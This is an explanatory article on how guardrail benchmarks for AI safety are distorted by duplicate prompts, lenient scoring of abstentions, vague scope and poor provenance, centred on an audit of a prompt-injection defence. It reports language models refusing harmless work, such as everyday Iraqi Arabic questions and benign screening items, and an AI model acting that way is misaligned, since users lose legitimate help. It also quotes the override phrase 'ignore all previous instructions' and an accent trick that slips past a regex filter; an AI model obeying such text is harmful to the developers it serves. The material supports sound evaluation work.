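# Common flaws in benchmarks for AI safety guardrails, and how they are corrected

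## What a guardrail benchmark measures

A guardrail is a classifier, a set of rules or a model that decides whether an AI system's input, output or action may pass. A company with a customer-service chatbot might place one guardrail before the language model to block attempts to misuse it, and another after it to block harmful replies. For each text, the guardrail returns a verdict: allow, block or, in some products, refer to a person. A guardrail benchmark is a collection of such texts, each labeled with the correct verdict. Researchers run the guardrail on the collection, compare its verdicts with the labels and publish the result as a percentage.

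Vendors then use these percentages to rank their products. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* describes GuardBench, a benchmark of 40 datasets from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, on which IBM's best guardrails scored 85% and 86% and the best rival scored 82%. A lead of three or four points is meaningful only if the benchmark is sound, and four flaws can distort the scores, usually upwards. A benchmark may contain the same prompt many times. Its scoring may be lenient when a guardrail returns no decision. Its scope, the written statement of what the guardrail must block and let through in a given application, may leave too much unspecified. Its provenance, the record of where the prompts and labels came from and exactly what was run, may be incomplete. There appears to be no survey of how common these flaws are, so the evidence comes from individual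 cases.

### What guardrails check, and how

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a documentation page for its NeMo Guardrails software, lists five points where a system can run a check. Input rails check the user's prompt before the language model receives it, and output rails check the reply. Retrieval rails filter documents fetched to answer a question, dialog rails keep a longer conversation within permitted bounds, and execution rails check tool calls, including their arguments and results. Input and output rails are the most common.

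Most benchmarks test only one or two of these places. XSTest, for instance, consists of 450 hand-written prompts, 250 of which are harmless questions that contain alarming words. Newer benchmarks cover actions. *ToolSafe* (2026) scores guardrails on single tool calls, and *OSGuard* (2026) scores them on the steps of an agent that operates a computer, with each step labelled as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. A good score in one place does not carry over to another. For example, a filter that reads only prompts will miss a harmful answer to an innocent question.

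The simplest guardrails are rules. In Red Hat Developer's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026), Rob Geada started with a text pattern that matches the phrase "ignore all previous instructions". The phrase is a common opening for prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the developer's instructions to the model. The pattern misses the phrase if an attacker types "Ignóre" with an accent. Geada then wrote about three dozen patterns, which stopped three blatant attacks but let four subtler ones through and blocked four harmless questions, including one about turning off a webcam filter.

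A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead. Geada's was a small one with 200 million parameters, built on the DeBERTa language model, and it judged 12 of his 13 test prompts correctly where the patterns had managed five. (He had picked eight of the 13 to show where patterns fail, so the comparison flatters the classifier.)

Other guardrails are language models that judge a text against a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that apply a policy the developer supplies at the time of use. A benchmark score for such a guardrail measures the model and the policy together. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had to write policies for several of the guardrails it compared in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. Its guideline for Google's ShieldGemma covered more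 than the four categories Google advertises.

### From prompt to score

Suppose a benchmark for prompt-injection guardrails includes the webcam question as one row in its dataset. In EvalHub, an open-source evaluation platform that Red Hat Developer uses for larger tests, a configuration file names the columns that hold the prompt and the label. Duplicate prompts distort the score. If the dataset also holds nine rewordings of the webcam question, a guardrail that misclassifies them because of the word "filter" may lose ten points for one weakness, and a guardrail that classifies them correctly may gain ten for one strength.

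The configuration file then translates the dataset's own labels into two classes, so that "jailbreak" means block and "benign" means allow. The webcam question is labelled benign. A person or program made that judgement, and if the benchmark doesn't record who or what made it and by what rule, it has a gap in provenance and readers can't check the label.

The correct label also depends on the guardrail's scope. "Allow" is right for the webcam question if the guardrail's task is to stop prompt injection, because the question contains none. A bank that wants its chatbot to discuss only banking would have good reason to block the same question. When the scope is vague, two careful people can give the same prompt opposite labels, and the benchmark then counts their disagreement as an error by the guardrail.

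The benchmark software now sends the prompt to the guardrail and receives a raw output. NeMo Guardrails, for example, returns a structured record with a status, the rules it applied and the time taken. The output depends on the software version, the list of patterns and, for a classifier, the suspicion threshold above which it blocks the prompt (0.5 in Geada's set-up). Unless the testers save these details, provenance is lost a second time, because nobody can tell what produced the score.

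A program must then parse the raw output into a verdict. Geada's code renames the status "success" to "allowed". Artificial Analysis had to convert outputs from guardrails that returned compact JSON, "harmful" or "unharmful", or a yes or no. If an output fits no format or a request times out, the case has no verdict. Each of Red Hat's two benchmark runs lists one such error on a separate line. This is good practice because silently dropping the case would remove a possible failure from the count.

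Scoring compares the verdict with the label. The pattern list blocks the webcam question, but the label is "allow", so the case counts as a wrongful block. Scoring is harder when there are three possible verdicts instead of two. The guardrails in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) can call a text safe, unsafe or controversial, and the report scores them twice, once counting controversial cases as unsafe and once counting them as safe. Its averages then use the better of the two scores on each benchmark. A user has to choose one setting in advance, so they can't rely on getting a score as high as that average. A rule that turns all verdicts into two classes is a decision convention, and it is often the reason abstentions are scored leniently.

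Last, the testers combine thousands of comparisons into one figure. Their method affects both the score and how much each earlier flaw contributes to it. Artificial Analysis gives its three datasets equal weight, although one of them, ToxicChat, supplies 5,083 of the 7,232 prompts. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) uses three versions of the F1 score, a common summary measure, and two of them give the same guardrail 0.866 and 0.852 on one test set. On model responses, a single version of F1 came to 0.756 in one test program and 0.671 in another.

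### Recall, precision and a guardrail that blocks everything

The usual measures all come from a table of four counts. Take an invented benchmark of 100 prompts, half of them attacks:

| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail allows |
|---|---|---|
| Attack (50) | 40 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Harmless (50) | 5 false positives | 45 true negatives |

Recall is the share of attacks that the guardrail blocks, 40 out of 50 or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it blocks, 5 out of 50 or 10%. Precision is the share of its blocks that are correct, 40 out of 45 or 88.9%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, 85 out of 100. F1 merges precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, which in counts is

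F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

or 80/95, which is 84.2%.

A guardrail that blocks every prompt has a recall of 100%. Red Hat Developer illustrates this with a two-line program that returns "BLOCK" for every prompt, and warns that collections made up only of risky prompts are common. The program would score perfectly on such a collection but make a chatbot useless. For the same reason, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which tests language models rather than guardrails, combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. The table below compares the block-everything program with the invented guardrail and Red Hat's two real ones, which ran on a different benchmark with roughly equal numbers of safe and risky prompts.

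| Guardrail | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80.0% | 10.0% | 88.9% | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| Blocks everything, same 100 prompts | 100.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Red Hat's pattern list | 16.5% | 3.3% | 86.7% | 27.8% | 51.1% |
| Red Hat's DeBERTa classifier | 82.3% | 2.3% | 97.9% | 89.4% | 88.9% |

The pattern list has respectable precision but misses five out of six attacks. It blocked four of six harmless questions in Geada's hand tests, but only about one in thirty of the benchmark's harmless prompts. The rates differ because Geada had chosen those four questions to trigger the patterns. A guardrail's false-positive rate therefore depends on the kind of harmless prompts used to measure it.

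F1 does not count true negatives. It penalizes indiscriminate blocking, but the size of the penalty depends on the share of prompts that are attacks. If that share is p, a guardrail that blocks everything has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 67% when half the prompts are attacks and 13% on ToxicChat, where about 7% of the prompts are toxic. Accuracy has the opposite problem on ToxicChat, since a guardrail that allows everything would be right about 93% of the time.

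Measures that cover the whole range of thresholds would avoid some of this, but they need a numerical risk score for each case. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which compares 19 guardrails, does not use them because many commercial services, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, return no such score. It reports recall, false-positive rate and F1 together, which is better than reporting F1 alone because very different balances of recall and precision can produce the same F1. In *TRACE* (2026), for example, which tests 18 guardrails on prompts, reasoning and final answers, LlamaGuard-2 and the ShieldGemma models have much higher recall than precision on all three.

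### The CASCADE audit

Published scores rarely come with enough detail for a reader to trace an error to the step that caused it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) provide that detail for their own guardrail, CASCADE, in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. The Model Context Protocol is a standard that language models use to call external tools. The model receives the tools' descriptions and results as text, so an attacker can hide instructions in them. CASCADE inspects this text and returns one of three verdicts: allow, block or review. A review verdict sends the case to a person.

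They tested three configurations. C1 is a rule engine on its own, with 93 text patterns. It either flags a text or does not, and never refers one. C2, a longer pipeline without a language model, has a rule module, a stage that compares the meaning of the text with 565 reference texts, and a policy stage that turns the results into a verdict. C3 adds a Llama 3 model, running on the same computer, that reassesses some of the cases C2 would refer.

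All three processed the same 5,000 records (3,479 malicious and 1,521 benign) in the same order. The evaluation used a fixed version of the code and identified the corpus by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single character changes. A record of every decision is also published, so others can recompute the counts without running CASCADE again.

On this corpus, C1 blocked 2,124 malicious records and 92 benign ones, which gives a recall of 61.1%, a false-positive rate of 6.05%, a precision of 95.8%, an accuracy of 71.1% and an F1 of 74.6%. Because about seven records in ten are malicious, the program that always answers "BLOCK" would have an accuracy of 69.6%. Its F1 would be 82.1%, so a ranking by F1 would place it above C1 even though it blocks every benign record. The saved records were also used to measure how copied prompts, referrals, the construction of the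 corpus and undocumented software behaviour had affected the headline figures.

The audit covers only one system, CASCADE, on one corpus, with no outside guardrail for comparison. The auditors were examining their own system, which gave them full access but also an interest in the outcome. They are frank about their mistakes, and this version supersedes two earlier ones, the first of which presented the results of the rule engine alone as those of the whole system. They had no held-out data (cases set aside during development) and tuned CASCADE on the corpus they then used to test it, so its scores are probably better than it would achieve on new traffic. These limits don't affect findings that rest on recounting the saved decisions, such as the finding that a single run yields two very different false-positive rates under two decision conventions. However, the size of each effect could be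 quite different for other systems or corpora.

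## Duplicate and near-duplicate prompts

Scores such as recall count records, and readers tend to assume that each record is a separate test. CASCADE's 5,000 records contain only 3,649 different texts, so more than a quarter are repeats. Repetition gives some prompts extra weight and makes the score look more precise than it is. If the guardrail's developers trained it on some of the copies, it may also get the others right because it has memorized the text.

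Some duplicate prompts match character for character, while others differ only in capital letters or spacing. Near-duplicates, which test the same request in different words, are the hardest to find. An example is the pair "How do I pick a lock?" and "What's a way to open a door without the key?"

### Finding the copies

A program can find exact copies by comparing the prompts' cryptographic hashes. If it first normalises the text by converting it to lower case and collapsing repeated spaces, it also catches copies that differ only in capitalisation or repeated spaces. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, hashed the normalised text of 3,663 Chinese-language prompts about law and compliance, and 3,551 remained after the copies were removed. In the CASCADE corpus, comparing the raw texts finds the same 1,351 surplus copies as comparing the normalised texts. Hashing takes little compute and almost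 never matches two different prompts, but it misses a copy with even one changed word.

To find texts that overlap without matching exactly, a program can cut each one into short overlapping pieces called shingles. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in the two together. For example, with shingles of five characters, "ignore all previous instructions" has 28 shingles and "ignore all prior instructions" has 25. They share 18, so their similarity is 18 / (28 + 25 − 18), or 0.51.

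Comparing every pair this way is slow for a large benchmark. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a preprint in which the vendor Constellation Network evaluates its own prompt-injection detector, had 12,111 prompts, or about 73 million pairs. To avoid comparing them all, it used MinHash, which applies a hash function to every shingle in a text and keeps only the smallest result. Across two texts, the smallest result is equally likely to come from any of their shingles, so the chance that both texts have the same minimum equals their Jaccard similarity. The share of minima that match over a hundred or so hash functions is therefore a good estimate of that similarity. The program then puts texts with partly matching minima into the same bucket and compares only those. *GATE AI* grouped prompts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more, a threshold at which the two "ignore" sentences would count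 as unrelated.

Embeddings can find reworded prompts that share little text. An embedding model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, and prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for a perfect match. This method could pair the two lock questions, but it may also pair prompts on the same topic that ask for different things.

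### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a benchmark contains "how do i turn off the webcam filter" and "how do i turn off the content filter". The first is harmless, but the second may be an attempt to switch off the chatbot's safeguards. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.50, almost the same as that of the two "ignore" sentences, which ask for the same thing. A threshold low enough to merge the "ignore" pair would come very close to merging this one too.

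Some benchmarks contain near-duplicates on purpose. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes WinoGrande, a test of language understanding built from pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, the reader must work out which of two surgeons got the easier cases in the first sentence, and which got the harder cases in the second. Deleting one of the two sentences as a duplicate would ruin the test. It would also ruin a guardrail benchmark that pairs attacks with similarly worded harmless prompts.

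The right threshold also depends on its purpose. Deleting near-duplicates calls for a high threshold, because a low one removes distinct test cases. The threshold can be lower when the aim is only to avoid splitting related prompts between the training and test data, since wrongly grouping two prompts does little harm. Even then, groups can grow by chaining. If A resembles B and B resembles C, the software may group all three although A and C have little in common.

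Researchers use different similarity thresholds to identify near-duplicates. According to *ToolSafe*, earlier researchers typically suspected a leak from training to test data only at a cosine similarity of 1.0, whereas *ToolSafe* treats anything below 0.9 as clean. That threshold is stricter, but it is still a choice. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), which deals with medical questions, instead reports the rate of near-duplicates at thresholds from 0.5 to 1.0, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the threshold.

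AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests from 2023, contains many near-duplicates. It was made to test whether language models can be tricked into harmful answers, but guardrail developers, including Goehausen and Sousa, use it too. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the test sets of the time and found that most had fewer than 100 unique behaviours. Its table lists 58 for AdvBench, or about one for every nine prompts.

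Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, scored the similarity of every pair of AdvBench prompts and counted a prompt as unique if its similarity to every other prompt was below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the 520 prompts (about 57) were unique. At 0.95, over 45% had a near-identical partner, leaving at most 286 unique. At 0.99, where a partner is almost an exact copy, at most 462 were unique. The 57 happens to be close to the 58 in the HarmBench table, but a slightly different threshold would have given another number.

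Because no threshold is generally accepted, Golchin and Wetter ran the same comparison on random subsets of the same size from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Nearly 94% of the GSM8K problems were unique at a threshold of 0.85. HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues designed to have many distinct behaviours, did far better than AdvBench, but 16% of its prompts were still duplicates at that threshold, compared with 3.5% in the GSM8K subset of the same size.

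The comparison makes it hard to dismiss AdvBench's duplicates as an accident of the threshold, but it probably overstates the problem somewhat. Harmful requests often share stock phrases such as "step-by-step instructions", so two requests can look alike while asking about unrelated crimes. The results at 0.95 and 0.99 are less open to this objection, and they still show too many duplicates for a set of 520 prompts.

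### How repeats change the score

Golchin and Wetter conclude that such repetition makes safety evaluations look optimistic. It can, but it can also do the reverse. Imagine a benchmark with 100 harmful rows that hold only 60 distinct prompts, because one of them appears 41 times. Everything then hangs on whether the guardrail catches that one:

| Guardrail | Repeated prompt (41 rows) | Other 59 prompts | Recall by row | Recall by distinct prompt |
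|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | caught | 36 caught | 77.0% | 61.7% |
| B | missed | 36 caught | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| C | missed | 50 caught | 50.0% | 83.3% |

A and B differ on only one prompt, but their row scores are 41 points apart. C recognises more distinct attacks than either A or B, but a ranking by row score would put it 27 points behind A.

The size of the distortion follows from a simple identity:

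score by row − score by distinct prompt = share of surplus rows × (score on surplus rows − score by distinct prompt)

In the example, 40 of the 100 rows are surplus. Guardrail A catches all of them, so the difference is 0.4 × (100 − 61.7), or about 15 points. If a guardrail did equally well on the surplus rows and on the distinct prompts, the difference would be zero however many copies there were.

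CASCADE comes close to that case. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş kept only the first record of each text, which removed 1,351 of the 5,000 records, and no metric changed by a full percentage point. Recall fell from 61.05% to 60.53% for C1, the rule engine, and from 94.77% to 94.63% for C2, the longer pipeline without a language model. C2's false-positive rate rose from 11.70% to 12.20%. The C2 figures count a referral to a person as a block. If surplus copies are about as common among the malicious records as in the whole corpus, C1's recall was only about two points higher on the surplus copies than on the distinct texts.

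The corpus has 1,120 repeated texts, which appear 2.2 times each on average, so no single text could affect the result as much as the prompt with 41 rows does. Conflicting labels on the same text would guarantee an error on one of the copies, but no text has them.

This result covers only identical texts. Many of the remaining 3,649 consist of another record's text inside a fixed template, which deduplication doesn't remove. Other corpora may also behave differently. It is safest to compute the score both by row and by distinct prompt, which takes almost no extra work once the verdicts exist. If the two scores agree, the copies haven't distorted the result, but if they differ, readers need to see both.

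Sometimes a user wants the row score. If a company samples its real traffic and finds the same attack 41 times in 100, the row score estimates the share of attacks that the guardrail would have stopped, because the repetition reflects how often people use each attack. But most benchmarks are not samples of traffic, and their copies usually reflect how someone compiled the data.

Rewordings can be useful because attackers reword their prompts. A benchmark might include ten versions of each request to test whether a guardrail that blocks one also blocks the rest. Testers should report those results by request as well as by prompt, for example as the share of requests for which the guardrail blocked every version.

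### Fewer independent cases than rows

Copies can leave a score unchanged and still make it look more certain than it is. The usual margin of error assumes that the rows are independent, and a guardrail that blocks one copy of a prompt will almost always block the others. Survey statisticians have the same difficulty when they interview several members of one household. They correct for it by calculating an effective sample size:

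effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of rows, m is the number of rows in each group of related prompts, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a group. ρ is 0 if knowing one prompt's result doesn't help predict the others in its group, and 1 if all the prompts in a group have the same result.

If 1,000 harmful rows come in groups of four and ρ = 1, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 3), or 250. The 95% margin of error for a recall of p is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the effective sample size. At 90% recall, the margin is 1.9 points for 1,000 independent rows but 3.7 points for 250. Two guardrails that score 90% and 93% might look clearly different if the rows are treated as independent, but could easily be equals given the larger margin. If the prompts in a group are rewordings and ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is 400 and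 the margin is 2.9 points.

By the same calculation, the effect is larger for AdvBench. If all the prompts for a given behaviour had the same result, its 520 prompts would be worth about 58 independent cases, and the margin of error at 90% recall would grow from 2.6 to 7.7 points. That is an extreme assumption, since a guardrail may well catch one wording and miss another.

The formula also assumes groups of equal size, and unequal groups reduce the effective sample size further. When ρ = 1, the effective sample size is n² divided by the sum of the squared group sizes. For the 100 rows with one prompt repeated 41 times, it is 10,000 / (41² + 59), or less than six.

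Nobody knows ρ in advance, and it differs from one guardrail to another. A more direct method is to resample whole lineage groups, each made up of a source prompt and everything copied or derived from it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that CASCADE's 5,000 records fall into 1,286 such groups, the largest with eleven records. They drew groups at random, with replacement, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and calculated the score from all the records in the groups drawn. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results. Copies always enter or leave the sample together, so they aren't treated as independent evidence.

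The table compares these ranges with the ones that treat every record as independent.

| Measure | Records treated as independent | Lineage groups resampled |
|---|---|---|
| C1 recall (61.05%) | 59.4–62.7% | 58.1–64.0% |
| C1 false-positive rate (6.05%) | 5.0–7.4% | 4.0–8.2% |
| C2 recall (94.77%) | 94.0–95.5% | 93.7–95.7% |
| C2 false-positive rate (11.70%) | 10.2–13.4% | 9.6–13.9% |

C1's range for recall is about 1.8 times as wide after resampling. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 3,479 malicious records measure C1's recall about as precisely as 1,000 independent records would. For C2, the equivalent is roughly 1,900. The gap between the two false-positive rates is still clear with the wider ranges, so in this case the correction makes the result less precise but doesn't change the ordering.

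Resampling helps only if it keeps groups of near-duplicates together. Goehausen and Sousa resampled their data 10,000 times, but they drew individual rows within each dataset and label. Their ranges therefore treat AdvBench's near-duplicates as independent, and more repetitions would not fix this.

### Copies in both training and test data

A guardrail trained on a prompt and its label can reproduce the label when the same prompt appears in a test. Chen found 28 prompts in both the training and the test data, and removing them reduced the test set from 635 prompts to 607. Reworded prompts can also give away the answer. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that, for language-model benchmarks in general, paraphrases and discussions of the test questions may remain in the training data after the exact questions are deleted.

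Splitting the rows at random makes such leaks very likely. Five-fold cross-validation, a common procedure, divides the rows into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, repeating until each part has been tested once. If a prompt has one other copy, there is about an 80% chance that the copy is in the training data when the prompt is tested. If it has three other copies, the chance that at least one is in the training data is 1 − (1/5)³, or more than 99%.

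A grouped split prevents this by putting every member of a group on the same side. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) presents a benchmark for AI tutors with 3,240 test cases in 360 families, each containing nine variations on the same trap. It assigns 108 whole families to development, for refining the scoring, and keeps the other 252 for the test. Splitting the individual cases at random would have put versions of nearly every trap on both sides.

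Goehausen and Sousa tested Constellation Network's detector with both a random split and a grouped split. The grouped split puts prompts in the same part if they come from the same parent text or if MinHash identifies them as near-duplicates. It also keeps the proportion of attacks about equal across the five parts. An earlier version of the paper did not balance the attacks this way, so the effect of leakage could not be separated from differences between the parts. In the current version, the drop in F1 from the random split to the grouped one should estimate how much the detector gains from having seen near-duplicates.

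The vendor's headline F1 of 97.4% nevertheless comes from the random split, and the text doesn't give the size of the drop, so buyers can't tell how much lower the score would be on unfamiliar attacks. The reported recall of 99.4% on AdvBench deserves particular caution because AdvBench has about nine prompts per behaviour, so the training data will almost always contain near-duplicates of a test prompt.

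The paper also offers a control as evidence against leakage. It shuffles the correct labels at random and shows that the detector's existing predictions then do no better than chance. This would happen whether or not the detector had memorised anything. Retraining the detector on shuffled labels would be more informative. The software supports this, but the routine check does not include it.

Grouped splits keep near-duplicates together only if the grouping method detects them. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that their method misses heavy paraphrasing, translation and encoded text, and they plan to add embeddings. Developers who test on someone else's benchmark can't regroup it with their own data this way, so they usually check for overlap instead. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) searched a guardrail's training data for text from two agent-safety benchmarks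 and found no matching runs of ten or more words. This rules out long verbatim copies, but a paraphrase that changes every few words would go undetected.

*StepGuard* (2026) uses embeddings to find the closest training example for each test instruction. At least 99.7% of the test instructions have a similarity below 0.90 to their closest match. Tool descriptions in the training data could also have given answers away, so the researchers removed training examples whose tools closely resembled those in the benchmarks and retrained the guardrail. Its scores did not fall systematically. Retraining takes a lot of compute, but it measures how the overlap affects the score, while similarity figures give only indirect evidence of this.

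None of these checks covers the training data of the language model on which a guardrail is built. Goehausen and Sousa consider it almost certain that this data includes several public prompt-injection sets, both for their own detector and for its competitors. HarmBench forbids developers to tune on its test behaviours or on any that are semantically identical, but a developer who builds on somebody else's model cannot confirm that the model meets this rule.

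## When the guardrail gives no verdict

Sometimes a guardrail returns no verdict on a case, and the testers have to decide how to score it. Changing the rule for these cases moves one of CASCADE's scores by 94 percentage points, while removing its duplicate records barely changed the scores.

### How verdicts go missing

Some guardrails deliberately refer a text to a person instead of giving a verdict. CASCADE, for example, returns "review" when a text looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to block. Guardrail designers don't intend any other kind of missing verdict.

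A guardrail built on a language model may also refuse to give a verdict. The model has usually had safety training, so it may treat a dangerous text it was given to classify as a request for help. A filter run by the company that hosts the model can also block the request before the model receives it. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), which presents a screening tool for AI-generated research plans, reports that a provider's filter blocked the requests in an early test of Claude Opus.

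In other cases the model does judge the text, but the benchmark software can't read the result. The output may break off at the length limit, or it may contain a paragraph where the software expects a single word. The software can also read a verdict from the wrong position in the output, a fault that pilot runs should catch. Finally, there may be no output because the request timed out or the connection failed.

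The safest way to handle an unreadable output is to record it as unreadable. Programmers often fill in a default value instead, so that one bad reply doesn't stop a run of thousands. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case in which a default value hid a failure. A language model rated the quality of code from 1 to 5, and a second model repeatedly rewrote the first model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. With nothing to grade against, the first model replied in prose that contained no ratings, and the parser silently filled in a 3 for each one. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the model's original 4s and 5s. The software therefore chose the broken instructions as the best, and only a human check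 caught the mistake.

The reverse also happened. After another rewrite, a model returned correct findings as a list instead of a single record, which crashed the scoring script. Depending on the set-up, the crash either stopped the whole run or produced a pass rate of 0%.

Wahi's account is one engineer's field report on code and contract review, not a study of guardrails, but a guardrail benchmark can fail in the same way. If the benchmark's parser treats unreadable output as "allow", a guardrail that returns only gibberish gets the same score as one that allows everything, which is about 93% accuracy on ToxicChat. If the parser defaults to "block", that guardrail gets 100% recall.

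### Retries

Sending a case again sometimes produces a verdict. Retrying is reasonable after a dropped connection, because a temporary fault is little evidence about the guardrail. But a refusal that recurs on every attempt is a property of the guardrail, and its users would encounter it too.

*Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), which tests how well language models, not guardrails, handle Iraqi Arabic, separates temporary failures from repeatable refusals. Each model can use up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) for an answer. If the answer is empty or the request fails with a transient error, the software waits, raises the limit to 8,192 tokens and retries up to twice, logging every recovery. Repeatable refusals count as failures, and the results also list them separately. One recent model consistently refused harmless questions about the meaning of everyday Iraqi words, classing them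 as policy violations, but answered all the questions in standard Arabic. The score would not have reflected this weakness if the testers had excluded refusals.

A few retries are usually enough to distinguish random failures from repeatable ones. If 5% of calls fail at random, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.05³, or one in 8,000, so nearly everything still missing after three attempts is a repeatable failure. This calculation doesn't hold during an outage, when many calls fail together. Alseelawi and Aljumaily found two published runs with scores near zero on one half of the benchmark, one of them below random guessing. Random guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right, so such a score pointed to a technical failure. They publicly withdrew both results and tested the models again.

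Testers should set the retry rule before the run, apply it to every guardrail, and retry only missing verdicts. Retrying wrong verdicts too means picking the best of several attempts, which favours guardrails whose verdicts vary. For example, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found 360 groups of identical texts in which every copy went to CASCADE's optional Llama 3 stage, and in 23 of them the copies received different verdicts.

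The rule should also resemble what the application will do. Requests that went to the Llama model took a median of 2.2 seconds on the auditors' laptop. On the same machine, a chatbot that waits only two seconds for its guardrail would miss more than half of those verdicts, even if the benchmark had waited long enough to receive them.

### Five ways to count the same results

Suppose a guardrail has used up its retries and leaves these results on an invented benchmark of 200 cases:

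| | Blocked | Allowed | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Benign (100) | 5 | 75 | 20 |

Its coverage, the share of cases on which it gives an allow or block verdict, is 150 out of 200, or 75%. It is slightly lower on harmful cases (70%) than on benign ones (80%). The scores depend on the decision convention:

| Treatment of the 50 undecided cases | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
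|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 90.0% | 85.7% | 6.3% |
| Credit them as correct | 92.5% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Read them as blocks | 82.5% | 90.0% | 25.0% |
| Read them as allows | 77.5% | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| Count each one as an error | 67.5% | 60.0% | 25.0% |

The 25% in the last row is a false-positive rate only in a loose sense, because it includes 20 benign cases that the guardrail neither blocked nor let through.

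The highest accuracy comes from counting all 50 abstentions as correct, and the lowest from counting them all as errors. They are 25 points apart because 25% of the cases were undecided, and they are the limits of what the guardrail could have scored if it had been forced to decide. Tossing a coin for each undecided case would give 80% on average.

Dropping the undecided cases gives a score of 90%, but that score describes the whole benchmark only if the guardrail would have done as well on those cases as on the others. That is unlikely if the guardrail abstains when a case is difficult.

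Counting abstentions as blocks or as allows matches what an application can do with them. An application "fails closed" if it blocks messages that get no verdict, and "fails open" if it delivers them. If the testers know which of these a user has chosen, the matching row gives the error rates that the user will see. Accuracy may be the wrong measure, though, because failing closed has the higher accuracy here but blocks a quarter of the benign messages.

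### Undecided cases are not a random sample

Dropping cases without a verdict distorts a benchmark's results most when the guardrail abstains more often on one class than on the other. Ali and colleagues asked five language models to screen 200 items, 100 of them stand-ins for hazardous material and 100 benign. They recorded scored answers, refusals, missing calls (no response captured) and technical failures separately.

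Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the 100 hazardous items and 18 of the 100 benign ones. It flagged 38% of the 29 hazardous items on which it gave a verdict. If refusals count as flags, its recall is 82% and its false-positive rate is 18%. If they count as passes, its recall is only 11%. The model's refusals distinguished the two classes better than its verdicts did, so an operator could treat a refusal as a warning. However, the operator would be relying on behaviour that nobody designed for screening and that a new version of the model might change.

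For another model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, 65 of the 200 responses were missing. They were split almost evenly between the two classes, so its recall of 78% on the remaining items is less distorted than Claude's 38%. When Ali and colleagues counted the missing responses as passes, recall fell to 54% and the false-positive rate fell from 18% to 12%. The researchers sent each item only once, so it isn't clear how many of the missing responses a retry would have recovered.

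The BioFirewall paper doesn't apply the same separation to its own tool's headline figure, which is that BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans. The tool can allow a plan, refuse it or flag it for review. The figure counts only refusals, so a legitimate plan flagged for review would not count against the tool.

### Referrals in the CASCADE results

The CASCADE audit shows how much a convention can matter when a guardrail refers most of its cases. C2, the pipeline without the Llama 3 review, gave these verdicts:

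| | Blocked | Allowed | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious (3,479) | 28 | 182 | 3,269 |
| Benign (1,521) | 23 | 1,343 | 155 |

If referrals and blocks both count as positives, C2 has a recall of 94.77% and a false-positive rate of 11.70%. If only blocks count, its recall is 0.80% and its false-positive rate is 1.51%. Both pairs of figures come from the same run, in which C2 blocked 51 of the 5,000 records and referred 3,424 (68.5%) to a person. The first pair makes C2 look like a good detector, even though it referred most records to reviewers.

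The convention for counting referrals also changes how C2 compares with C1, the rule engine that never refers a case. C1's false-positive rate of 6.05% is about half of C2's if referrals count as positives, and four times C2's if they don't.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş traced all 23 wrongly blocked records behind the 1.51% to a filter that was designed to check replies but that the pipeline ran on the beginning of the input. The filter reacted to words such as "password". The low rate therefore describes that filter and does not measure how well the rest of C2 distinguishes benign texts from malicious ones.

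C3, which adds the Llama 3 review, has exactly the same confusion matrix as C2 when referrals count as positives:

| | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 51 | 1,543 |
| Referred | 3,424 (68.5%) | 1,932 (38.6%) |
| Allowed | 1,525 | 1,525 |
| Recall, referrals counted as positives | 94.77% | 94.77% |
| False-positive rate, referrals counted as positives | 11.70% | 11.70% |
| Recall, only blocks counted | 0.80% | 42.28% |
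| False-positive rate, only blocks counted | 1.51% | 4.73% |

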